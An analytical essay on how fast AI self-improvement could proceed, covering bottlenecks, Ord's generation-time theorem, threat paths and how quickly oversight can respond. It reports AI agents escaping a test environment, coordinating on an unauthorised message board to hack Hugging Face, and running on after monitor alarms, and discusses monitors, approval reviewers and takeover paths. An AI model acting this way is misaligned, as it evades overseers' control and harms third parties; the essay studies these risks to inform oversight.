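Suppose AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast. That part then takes 9% of the original total time and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 19% as long, which makes it 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the job would take 10% as long, so it can never go more than ten times as fast. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this calculation, known as Amdahl's law, to science. In its example, speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole job only about 65% faster.

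*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same argument about AI companies. It suggests that if AI does 95% of the work, the last 5% can still limit the pace, whether it consists of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. By Amdahl's law, the work could then go at most twenty times faster. That would still be a drastic speed-up, so oversight might not keep up even if people always did 5% of the work.

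The human share may also shrink. If each new model automates half of what people still do, their share falls from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, and the limit on the speedup rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Tadepalli uses the length of research tasks to estimate how fast this might happen. Each doubling of METR's time horizon would automate about 60% of the work people still do, cutting a 10% share to 4% and then 1.6%. Two doublings take less than nine months on METR's current trend. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to software, so two doublings would take about a year and a half with fixed compute.

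This estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. In practice, length alone doesn't determine whether AI can do a task. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment should get the company's compute, yet this could be one of the last things AI learns to do well. The data come from 96 tasks, and Tadepalli's plausible range implies that each doubling automates 30% to 73% of the remaining work. Companies could also keep people doing some steps, such as reviewing results, even when AI could do them.

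Amdahl's law is also unduly strict if AI can partly make up for scarce human work. A company short of people with good judgement might try a hundred ideas instead of choosing the best three, provided that it has the compute. Tadepalli's model allows for this, and gives the ceiling on research as

highest possible speed-up = (1 / human share)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ now measures how well one research task can stand in for another. When σ is zero, this is the limit in Amdahl's law, and a human share of 10% allows a tenfold speed-up. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same share allows a speed-up of about 370 times. Reaching that ceiling would take unlimited AI labour, so the real gain would be smaller. But the difference between 10 and 370 shows how much depends on σ, and Tadepalli considers everything from 0 to 0.83 possible. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research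 and Development*, likewise finds that the effect of AI on a field depends on the strength of its bottlenecks, as well as on the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

People sometimes avoid a bottleneck by reorganising the work. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug makers, who got round Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. Even so, it took them years of trial and negotiation with regulators to change the industry.

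### How many researchers can work at once

The speed of research may be limited even when no human work remains. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some improvements only become apparent after others are in place. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more engineers work at the same time, but someone has to develop those tools first.

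AI research has similar constraints. Even within a single training run, each step depends on earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, divide themselves among promising ideas and combine their results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". We can learn little about it from past growth rates, because companies have usually been short of researchers rather than ways to divide the work.

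What happens after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on *r* still applies. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

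AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train these systems to think more differently from one another than people do, but at present they are much more alike than people are.

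Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and deadline, such as a week to speed up the training of a small language model. METR's experiment on a similar task found that agents' results levelled off as spending rose, but it could not show whether this was due to duplicated work or a shortage of easy improvements. With a fixed deadline, researchers could find the group size at which extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise it.

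## How long each round of improvement takes

No matter how many AI researchers a company runs, it has to wait for a new model to finish training before using that model to build the next one. The growth equation doesn't include this wait, so every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in August 2026 that the length of the wait determines which kinds of explosion are possible. Ord calls it the generation time, meaning the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helped to build.

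### Doublings that get shorter

Ord's simplest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the research that makes computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on the new computers, so they work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

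Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time even if the speed doesn't double each time. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and their total grows without limit. A hundred rounds take about 10 years and a million take about 29.

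Even if every round takes at least three months, however good the AI becomes, growth can still be faster than any exponential if each round multiplies capability by more than the last. If capability doubles in the first three months, then quadruples, then rises 16-fold and then 256-fold, it is about 33,000 times as high after a year. After two years the multiple has 77 digits. Capability is still finite then, because only eight rounds have finished and each had a finite gain, and it remains finite on any later date for the same reason.

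This case would look like Solomonoff's if we measured only doubling times. Here the doubling time falls from three months to 11 days within the first year and keeps falling towards zero, even though the generation time never changes. Doubling time depends on both how long a loop takes and how much it improves capability, so a loop that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two months.

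### Ord's theorem

Let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the duration of the *n*th round and Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> the capability gained in it. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

ΣT<sub>n</sub> is finite and ΣΔA<sub>n</sub> is infinite

The durations of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to more than any limit. The gains don't have to increase from one round to the next. Adding one point per round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, because that sum also eventually passes every limit.

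A process can meet one condition by any margin and still fail the other. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds finish within two years. But if the first round adds 10 points of capability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The three-month rounds with soaring gains have the opposite problem, because their total gain has no limit but infinitely many of them would take infinite time.

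The theorem describes what happens eventually, which may have little to do with danger. Ord compares two processes just on either side of the theorem's dividing line. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2<sup>A</sup>, where *A* is its current level. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds 1/*n* points. Only the second reaches infinity, but it takes about 100 years and has gained just 20 points after 18 years. If the first starts at 1, its capability is a 620-digit number after about two years, which makes it far more worrying over the next decade.

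### Rounds in practice

AI can improve AI in several ways, and the rounds differ enormously in length.

| What changes | Length of a round | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Seconds to minutes | Nearly all of it |
| The same model, through further training | Weeks to months | Designing the training, preparing data, finding faults |
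| A new model, trained from scratch | Three months or more, plus preparation | The same steps, and the run itself if training becomes more efficient |
| Chips and factories | Years, or decades for a new way of making chips | Design, but much less of the construction |

The shortest rounds are probably not enough for an explosion. An AI agent that kept rewriting the software around itself would find some improvements, but Ord thinks these would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Further training changes the model itself, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving one model this way instead of training a new one from scratch. They say it is unclear how far this can go, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs limit progress.

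Rounds that depend on building more computing capacity are getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the lead time between planning the capacity and having it. At recent growth rates, a company like OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Training runs have also been getting longer. In a 2025 analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this to stop around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029, because runs of more than about nine months make little sense. A company that needs a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and methods and train for less time. If these improvements make each day of training *g* times as valuable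 every year, the best length in a simple version of this trade-off is

1 / ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so *g* is about 4 and the best length for a run is 8.6 months. If AI raised the gain from algorithms to 30-fold a year, the best length would fall to a little over three months. Faster progress gives companies a reason to shorten their runs, but a fairly weak one, since *g* would have to be about 160,000 for the best length to be one month. Competition could push companies to release models sooner than these estimates imply.

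A round also takes longer than its training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a process that includes running experiments at various scales, generating data and training models that are never released. OpenAI also lists writing tests, building the infrastructure to try ideas at scale and catching unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole round, so AI that speeds up only the coding may barely shorten it.

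The gaps between releases can make rounds look shorter than they are. Todd notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos about two months after that. A company can work on several models at once, just as a shipyard with three docks can launch a ship every month even if each takes three months to build. But if a new model produces a useful idea, the company still has to test it and train a later model before that model can benefit. Ord shows that a continuous process with such a fixed delay can grow faster than exponentially but cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

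### Using better methods to train faster

Companies could use gains in training efficiency to shorten their training runs. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a company can either train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion.

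Suppose software has to become twice as good five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company now needs two, so retraining causes the largest proportional delay in the fastest scenarios.

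This estimate assumes that runs have been getting shorter as research sped up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table shows how long capability then takes to reach infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
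|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In Forethought's model, retraining makes the explosion take two to three times as long, or more, but doesn't prevent it. This assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter without limit, which Ord doubts. Forethought calls its analysis rough and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot split shorter runs efficiently across their chips. The model also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, which would make progress faster. Its figures are most useful for the months before the runs become implausibly short.

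### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks each kind of round probably has some minimum length, and finds it plausible that each round multiplies capability by a similar factor. An explosion would then have four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

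Suppose capability doubles every round, and a round takes a year when people do the research. As AI takes over, each round takes half as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, capability would become infinite after 24 months. If no round can take less than a month, capability at 24 months is only 32 times its starting level, but it is then doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears the ceiling. With a minimum of three months per round, it would grow only 16-fold a year.

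Nobody has measured these minimum lengths, and Ord doesn't estimate them. The four phases are therefore a likely order of events rather than a forecast, and the middle two could be mild or extreme. The phases also depend on the gain per round. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth at machine speed would be linear. If the percentage kept rising, growth would remain faster than exponential even after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

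Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion before it gets near perfect intelligence, which is where some writers expect it to end. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words. The AI system that starts the process may have flaws that its successors can't overcome. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would have to produce a system that is good at everything.

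Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an interview that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably".

### What an overseer could learn from generation times

A rising growth rate is weak evidence of an unbounded explosion. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it rises about 310-fold in a year but never becomes infinite. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, where progress has apparently doubled in speed. But the analysis of particular bottlenecks is not public.

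No measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that growth runs to infinity, because that depends on every future round. Ord accepts that a measured *r* above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how *r* is changing and how far companies can shorten their rounds.

A bounded explosion could still be too fast for oversight. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. If each round took three months, every new system would be two and a half years ahead of the one before, measured at that same human pace. Society would have little chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, because companies would skip most of the intermediate levels of capability. If rounds were much shorter, the jumps would be smaller, but evaluators would have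 far more systems to examine.

Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues similarly want companies to report how much training runs and experiments hold back progress. Generation time has a practical advantage over measures of capability because it is measured in days and needs no benchmark that models can outgrow. But companies would need a common rule for when a round begins and ends, since their projects overlap. They may also consider the figures commercially sensitive, as Anthropic did with much of what it showed METR. If so, they could report them to governments in confidence.

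These reports would also show how much a given delay lengthens a round. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. A two-week pause adds about 15% to a three-month round but doubles the length of a two-week round. As rounds get shorter, safety checks that take a fixed time will take up a larger share of each round, and companies will have a stronger incentive to cut them.

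## When a system could threaten humanity

Shorter rounds bring new systems sooner, but they endanger humanity only if some of those systems could kill everyone or permanently take away people's control of their future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history and still fall far short of that threshold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares today's models to aeroplanes, which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Later systems may be more like weapons-usable nuclear material, and he would call only systems of that kind a threat to humanity.

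How dangerous a system is also depends on who can use it and what it can reach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and computer security, so anyone may use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A system could therefore threaten humanity if its abilities, combined with the access it has or could get, open a realistic path to that outcome.

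Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, distinguishes three threats from AI: small groups that misuse it to make weapons, AI systems with goals of their own, and powerful actors who use it to impose totalitarian rule. These threats require different abilities, and faster AI research shortens the time to each by a different amount.

### Weapons of mass death

Biological weapons cause the most concern because a pathogen can spread by itself. Helping someone with a known pathogen only requires an AI system to explain what experts already know in a way that a less skilled person can use. Helping with a new pathogen is harder because the system has to replace specialists who are scarce even in large weapons programmes.

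Someone still has to obtain materials, produce the agent, keep it viable and release it without getting caught. Much of this takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested whether AI makes up for a lack of that skill. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

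So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models it tested did not give novices the skills of virologists, but it is weak evidence about current models because those are several generations newer.

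Governments with weapons programmes already have laboratories and trained staff, so a lack of manual skill limits them less. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Anthropic also explains that refusing dangerous requests is difficult because a weapons maker could present the work as ordinary medicine. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

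Faster research shortens only part of this path. Suppose designing a weapon takes three years, and producing and testing it takes one. AI that does the design a hundred times as fast cuts the total from 48 months to about 12, and making the AI even faster would save less than two more weeks. Chan and colleagues list slow experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation as reasons why even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Attackers who ignore regulation would still face slow experiments and need specialised materials.

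Even a successful biological attack would probably not be existential, because killing everyone would require a pathogen to reach isolated populations and defeat every countermeasure. In describing the dangers that Anthropic foresaw in 2023 and 2024, Amodei similarly distinguishes biological weapons made with AI, which could threaten millions of people, from AI systems acting on their own, which could in extreme cases threaten humanity.

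### AI systems acting against human control

An AI system that pursued something its operators did not want would need to be able to hide its aims from the people testing it, break out of the computers that contain it, obtain money and compute to keep running, and stick to a plan while people tried to stop it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure, and to win people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Chan and colleagues add that a system doing AI research could "poison" the development of its successors so that they share its aims.

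The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February, the report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It found experts deeply divided on how likely loss of control is. The report came before Mythos Preview and before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company that summer.

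A system could escape mostly by digital means, but to stay free permanently it would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips for its data centres, all of which people provide. A system that killed everyone while it still depended on them would soon stop running. It would first need robots that could run an industrial economy, or people who kept the economy going on its behalf. AI is getting better at controlling robots. On one simulated robotics test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But a simulated test doesn't cover building the factories needed to make robots in large numbers.

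People could also hand over control without any AI system escaping. If AI systems run power grids, armies and companies better and more cheaply than people can, each transfer of responsibility may look sensible, but together the transfers could leave nobody able to take control back. This would take years, and people could stop it at many points if they noticed where it was heading.

Faster AI research shortens this path more than the path to a weapon. The same progress that makes a system useful, such as better programming and longer plans, also supplies most of the abilities it would need to escape. Automated research also gives AI systems access to the code and training runs of their successors. Only the last part, replacing people in the physical economy, still depends on construction and manufacturing.

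Anthropic judged in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, where misalignment means goals that conflict with what the developers intended. If such a model existed, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case for low risk therefore depends mainly on the models being aligned or limited in ability. METR agreed that the risk was low, mostly because of the models' limited ability.

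### A small group taking power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Amodei worries about a fully automated drone army that would obey unlawful commands that trained soldiers might refuse, and about AI that infers the private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Chan and colleagues add targeted persuasion of important decision-makers and a decisive advantage in cyber attack. They also point out that if government work were automated, a usurper would need the cooperation of fewer officials.

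The group can supply whatever the AI lacks, including legal authority, money and people who give orders. The amount of physical work left depends on who the group is. A few employees of an AI company would have to acquire weapons or win over people who have them. A government that already commands an army could start by automating it, though it would still have to manufacture the drones.

The faster AI research moves, the more capability a developer gains from a given head start. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. If capability doubles every year, a four-month lead puts a developer 26% ahead. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's models 16 times as capable as its rivals'. A developer whose research speeds up before anyone else's could gain an even larger lead, though it may never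 get that lead if rivals can copy or steal the new methods. Chan and colleagues warn that the fear of such a gap could itself lead a rival state to strike first.

Such a seizure of power counts as existential only if it is permanent. Past dictatorships ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of their own officials. A regime with automated police and soldiers would no longer depend on that support and might be less vulnerable to a ruler's death or a lost war, but nobody can know in advance that it would last forever.

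### Better than people at enough things

Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Amodei expects something close to this, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his forecast that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its exponential rate. Pachocki argues that an AI system doesn't have to match people at everything to be very useful or very dangerous, because "it just needs to surpass enough" of their abilities.

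The three paths support Pachocki's view. An AI system could help people make a known pathogen without surpassing experts at anything, because giving more people the experts' knowledge would be enough. A group using AI to try to take power could itself do whatever the AI did badly. A system acting alone would need the broadest set of abilities, but it could pay people, or deceive them, to get them to do what it could not. If it were good at AI research, it might build a successor without its weaknesses.

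*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes an older reason to think that generality matters, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. Bostrom noted that calculators and chess programs already beat people at narrow tasks, but he thought machines would raise additional and more profound issues only once they were general enough to substitute for people across the board. This is compatible with Pachocki's claim, because a system can substitute for people without surpassing them. A system that was only as good as an ordinary professional at most kinds of work could still run as millions of copies that work without sleep.

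Pachocki's claim is too vague about what counts as "enough". No test can confirm or refute it unless someone specifies which abilities are enough for which kind of harm. A system that is superhuman at four of the five things a plan requires may still achieve nothing, because a plan fails if any essential step fails. Pachocki concedes part of this problem when he says that it becomes harder to tell how capable an AI system is as it surpasses people in more respects.

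### From capability to power

The best-known argument that AI will not quickly become dangerous is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A new method changes the world only after companies turn it into products, people adopt them and organisations restructure around them, and each step has its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

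This delay would also protect people from a system with bad aims. Nobody puts an untested system in charge of an army, so it would first have to perform reliably in many less important jobs, where people could discover its faults. Operators can limit its access to what each task requires, monitor its actions and install devices that shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, two of the skills that stories about an AI takeover rely on most.

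One forecast of rapid AI progress has proved partly right. In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). That was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was between 20% and 40% in January 2026. Even Amodei expects AI to take some time to spread through society after it reaches human level.

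The same figures support the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI spread slowly through the economy but very quickly through the company that made it, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Someone using AI to break into computers also doesn't have to wait for institutions to reorganise. Pachocki stresses that agents able to enter most infrastructure could affect much of the world directly, even without a body. And the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work only if companies take them, and a company in a race loses time by doing so.

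Pachocki's argument also has a gap, because breaking into a system does not by itself give an attacker control of it. Someone who breaks into a power company can cause a blackout, but its engineers can disconnect the computers and restore the supply by hand. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and Pachocki wants them to do so while there is still time. To turn many break-ins into lasting control, an attacker would have to keep beating defenders who now knew about the attack.

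Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about the physical economy than about computer networks and AI companies. If they are right about the physical economy, making research ten times as fast will not make AI systems ten times as powerful in the world, and people will have some time to react even after a dangerous capability appears. How much time they have will depend on what the threat requires, since building a new weapon or a robot workforce would take far longer than stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

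### From paths to thresholds

AI companies translate these dangers into capability thresholds so that they have rules they can apply to a particular model. They test each new model for specified dangerous abilities and must strengthen safeguards if it reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set the protections required at each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not provide them in time.

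The table gives the main thresholds in simplified form. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Biology | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | Blocks risky uses in general-access models and gives vetted organisations fuller access | AI doubles the pace of overall AI progress |
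| OpenAI | High: helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people | High: is worth a skilled mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |
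| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example twofold, or AI can replace any team of AI researchers at similar cost |

These thresholds all describe stages before a system could threaten humanity. A rule that applied only once a system could kill everyone would apply too late. The AI research thresholds describe no direct harm. Companies include them because automated research could make the other dangers arrive sooner, and Amodei gives the same reason for wanting mandatory tests of automated research.

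The definitions also differ in what a tester has to know. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds mostly describe what a model can help a person do, which a company can study with volunteers. Google DeepMind's refer to expected harm, so its staff must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how well society would defend itself. Expected harm is closer to what matters but harder to check. Google DeepMind also has a separate threshold for harmful manipulation, but no company in the table has one for helping a small group seize power, a risk that would depend less on what the model could do than on who gave it orders.

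Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its AI research threshold refers to a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Even a fourfold gain in productivity may not double progress. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. Such changes can correct mistakes, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare this year's judgement with last year's.

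### Where models stood in late 2026

Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to help with known weapons. It applied CB-1 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and to Claude Opus 5.5 in September. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

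In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model's help. The task concerned either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

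However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Replacing a rare expert would require judgement about which ideas will work, and the exercise suggests that the model still lacks it. But the model saves a great deal of time for people who have that judgement, which is a reason to worry about state programmes even if a model is below the threshold.

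Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company never said what result would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubts that such a test would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. A feasibility score of 3 leaves room for gradual improvement, but if one new technique fixed the models' judgement, the next score could be far above any sensible threshold.

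Computer security is further along. In August 2026 OpenAI presented evidence that GPT-6 Astra may have reached its Critical level for cyber attack. Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Pachocki wrote in September that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Anthropic's models show the same trend. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws in a test on known software vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Pachocki's "enough" is probably closest in this area. This matters for loss of control as well as for crime, because a system with these skills can also escape from the computers it runs on.

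The dispute over AI research is sharper. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and had not caused the acceleration described in its threshold. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate is close to the threshold, so the answer depends on how much of the acceleration Anthropic attributes to AI and which years it compares. In February, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier version of the threshold, it admitted that ruling out a crossing took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

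## How fast oversight can work

Companies keep improving their models while reviewers decide whether the last one was safe. If a review takes 90 days and AI progress continues at its current pace, the developer is three months ahead of the findings when they appear. If progress were ten times faster, the developer would be ahead by about thirty months of progress at today's pace. To keep that gap to three months, reviewers would have to finish in nine days.

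The calculation is

progress during a review = length of the review × pace of progress

with the pace as a multiple of today's. The result is higher if progress accelerates during the review. If the pace doubles smoothly over the 90 days, for example, the developer makes about 130 days' worth of progress.

More reviewers can clear a backlog without making any single review faster. Suppose again that a company finishes a system every six months and its evaluators need nine months to examine one. A second team would let the company examine every system, but each verdict would still come nine months after the system was finished. To shorten the delay, the teams would have to split each examination, which works only if neither part depends on the results of the other. The company could also leave each system unused until its review is over, which would postpone its use but avoid the safety risk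 of using it unexamined.

The table applies the formula to one real case for each step of oversight.

| Step | Case | How long it took | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm | An OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot | 15 minutes or less | 2.5 hours |
| Human decision to stop | The same agent | About 2.5 hours | About a day |
| Human review of code | A typical change at Google in 2018 | Under 4 hours | Under 2 days |
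| Testing before release | GPT-4 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Outside review of a safety report | METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days | 10 months |
| Incident investigation | The Hugging Face breach, from alarm to full report | 38 days | 12 months |
| Legislation | The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months | 53 years |

### Alarms and approvals

Monitoring is fast because software does most of it. A second AI model reads what an agent has written and done, and alerts people if something looks wrong. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites the OpenAI agent in the table. A person began to look at it three minutes after the alarm, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

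Groups of agents can act quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message and exchanged over a thousand messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases by itself.

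False alarms are the main reason to keep a person involved. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each dangerous run it catches. Automatically shutting down every flagged run would stop a lot of useful work, and a company under pressure might respond by making the monitor less sensitive.

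AI has also begun to replace people in approving what agents do. Agents at OpenAI normally work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where most actions need no permission. For actions outside it, an AI reviewer increasingly decides whether to give permission. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review, and the reviewer approves about 99% of such requests, so it would refuse about seven. A poor reviewer would approve about as many if nearly all requests were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how well the reviewer works. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on dangerous actions and was satisfied enough to use it internally. But it still advises customers to have people approve consequential actions, since its monitoring can miss problems.

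### More code than people can read

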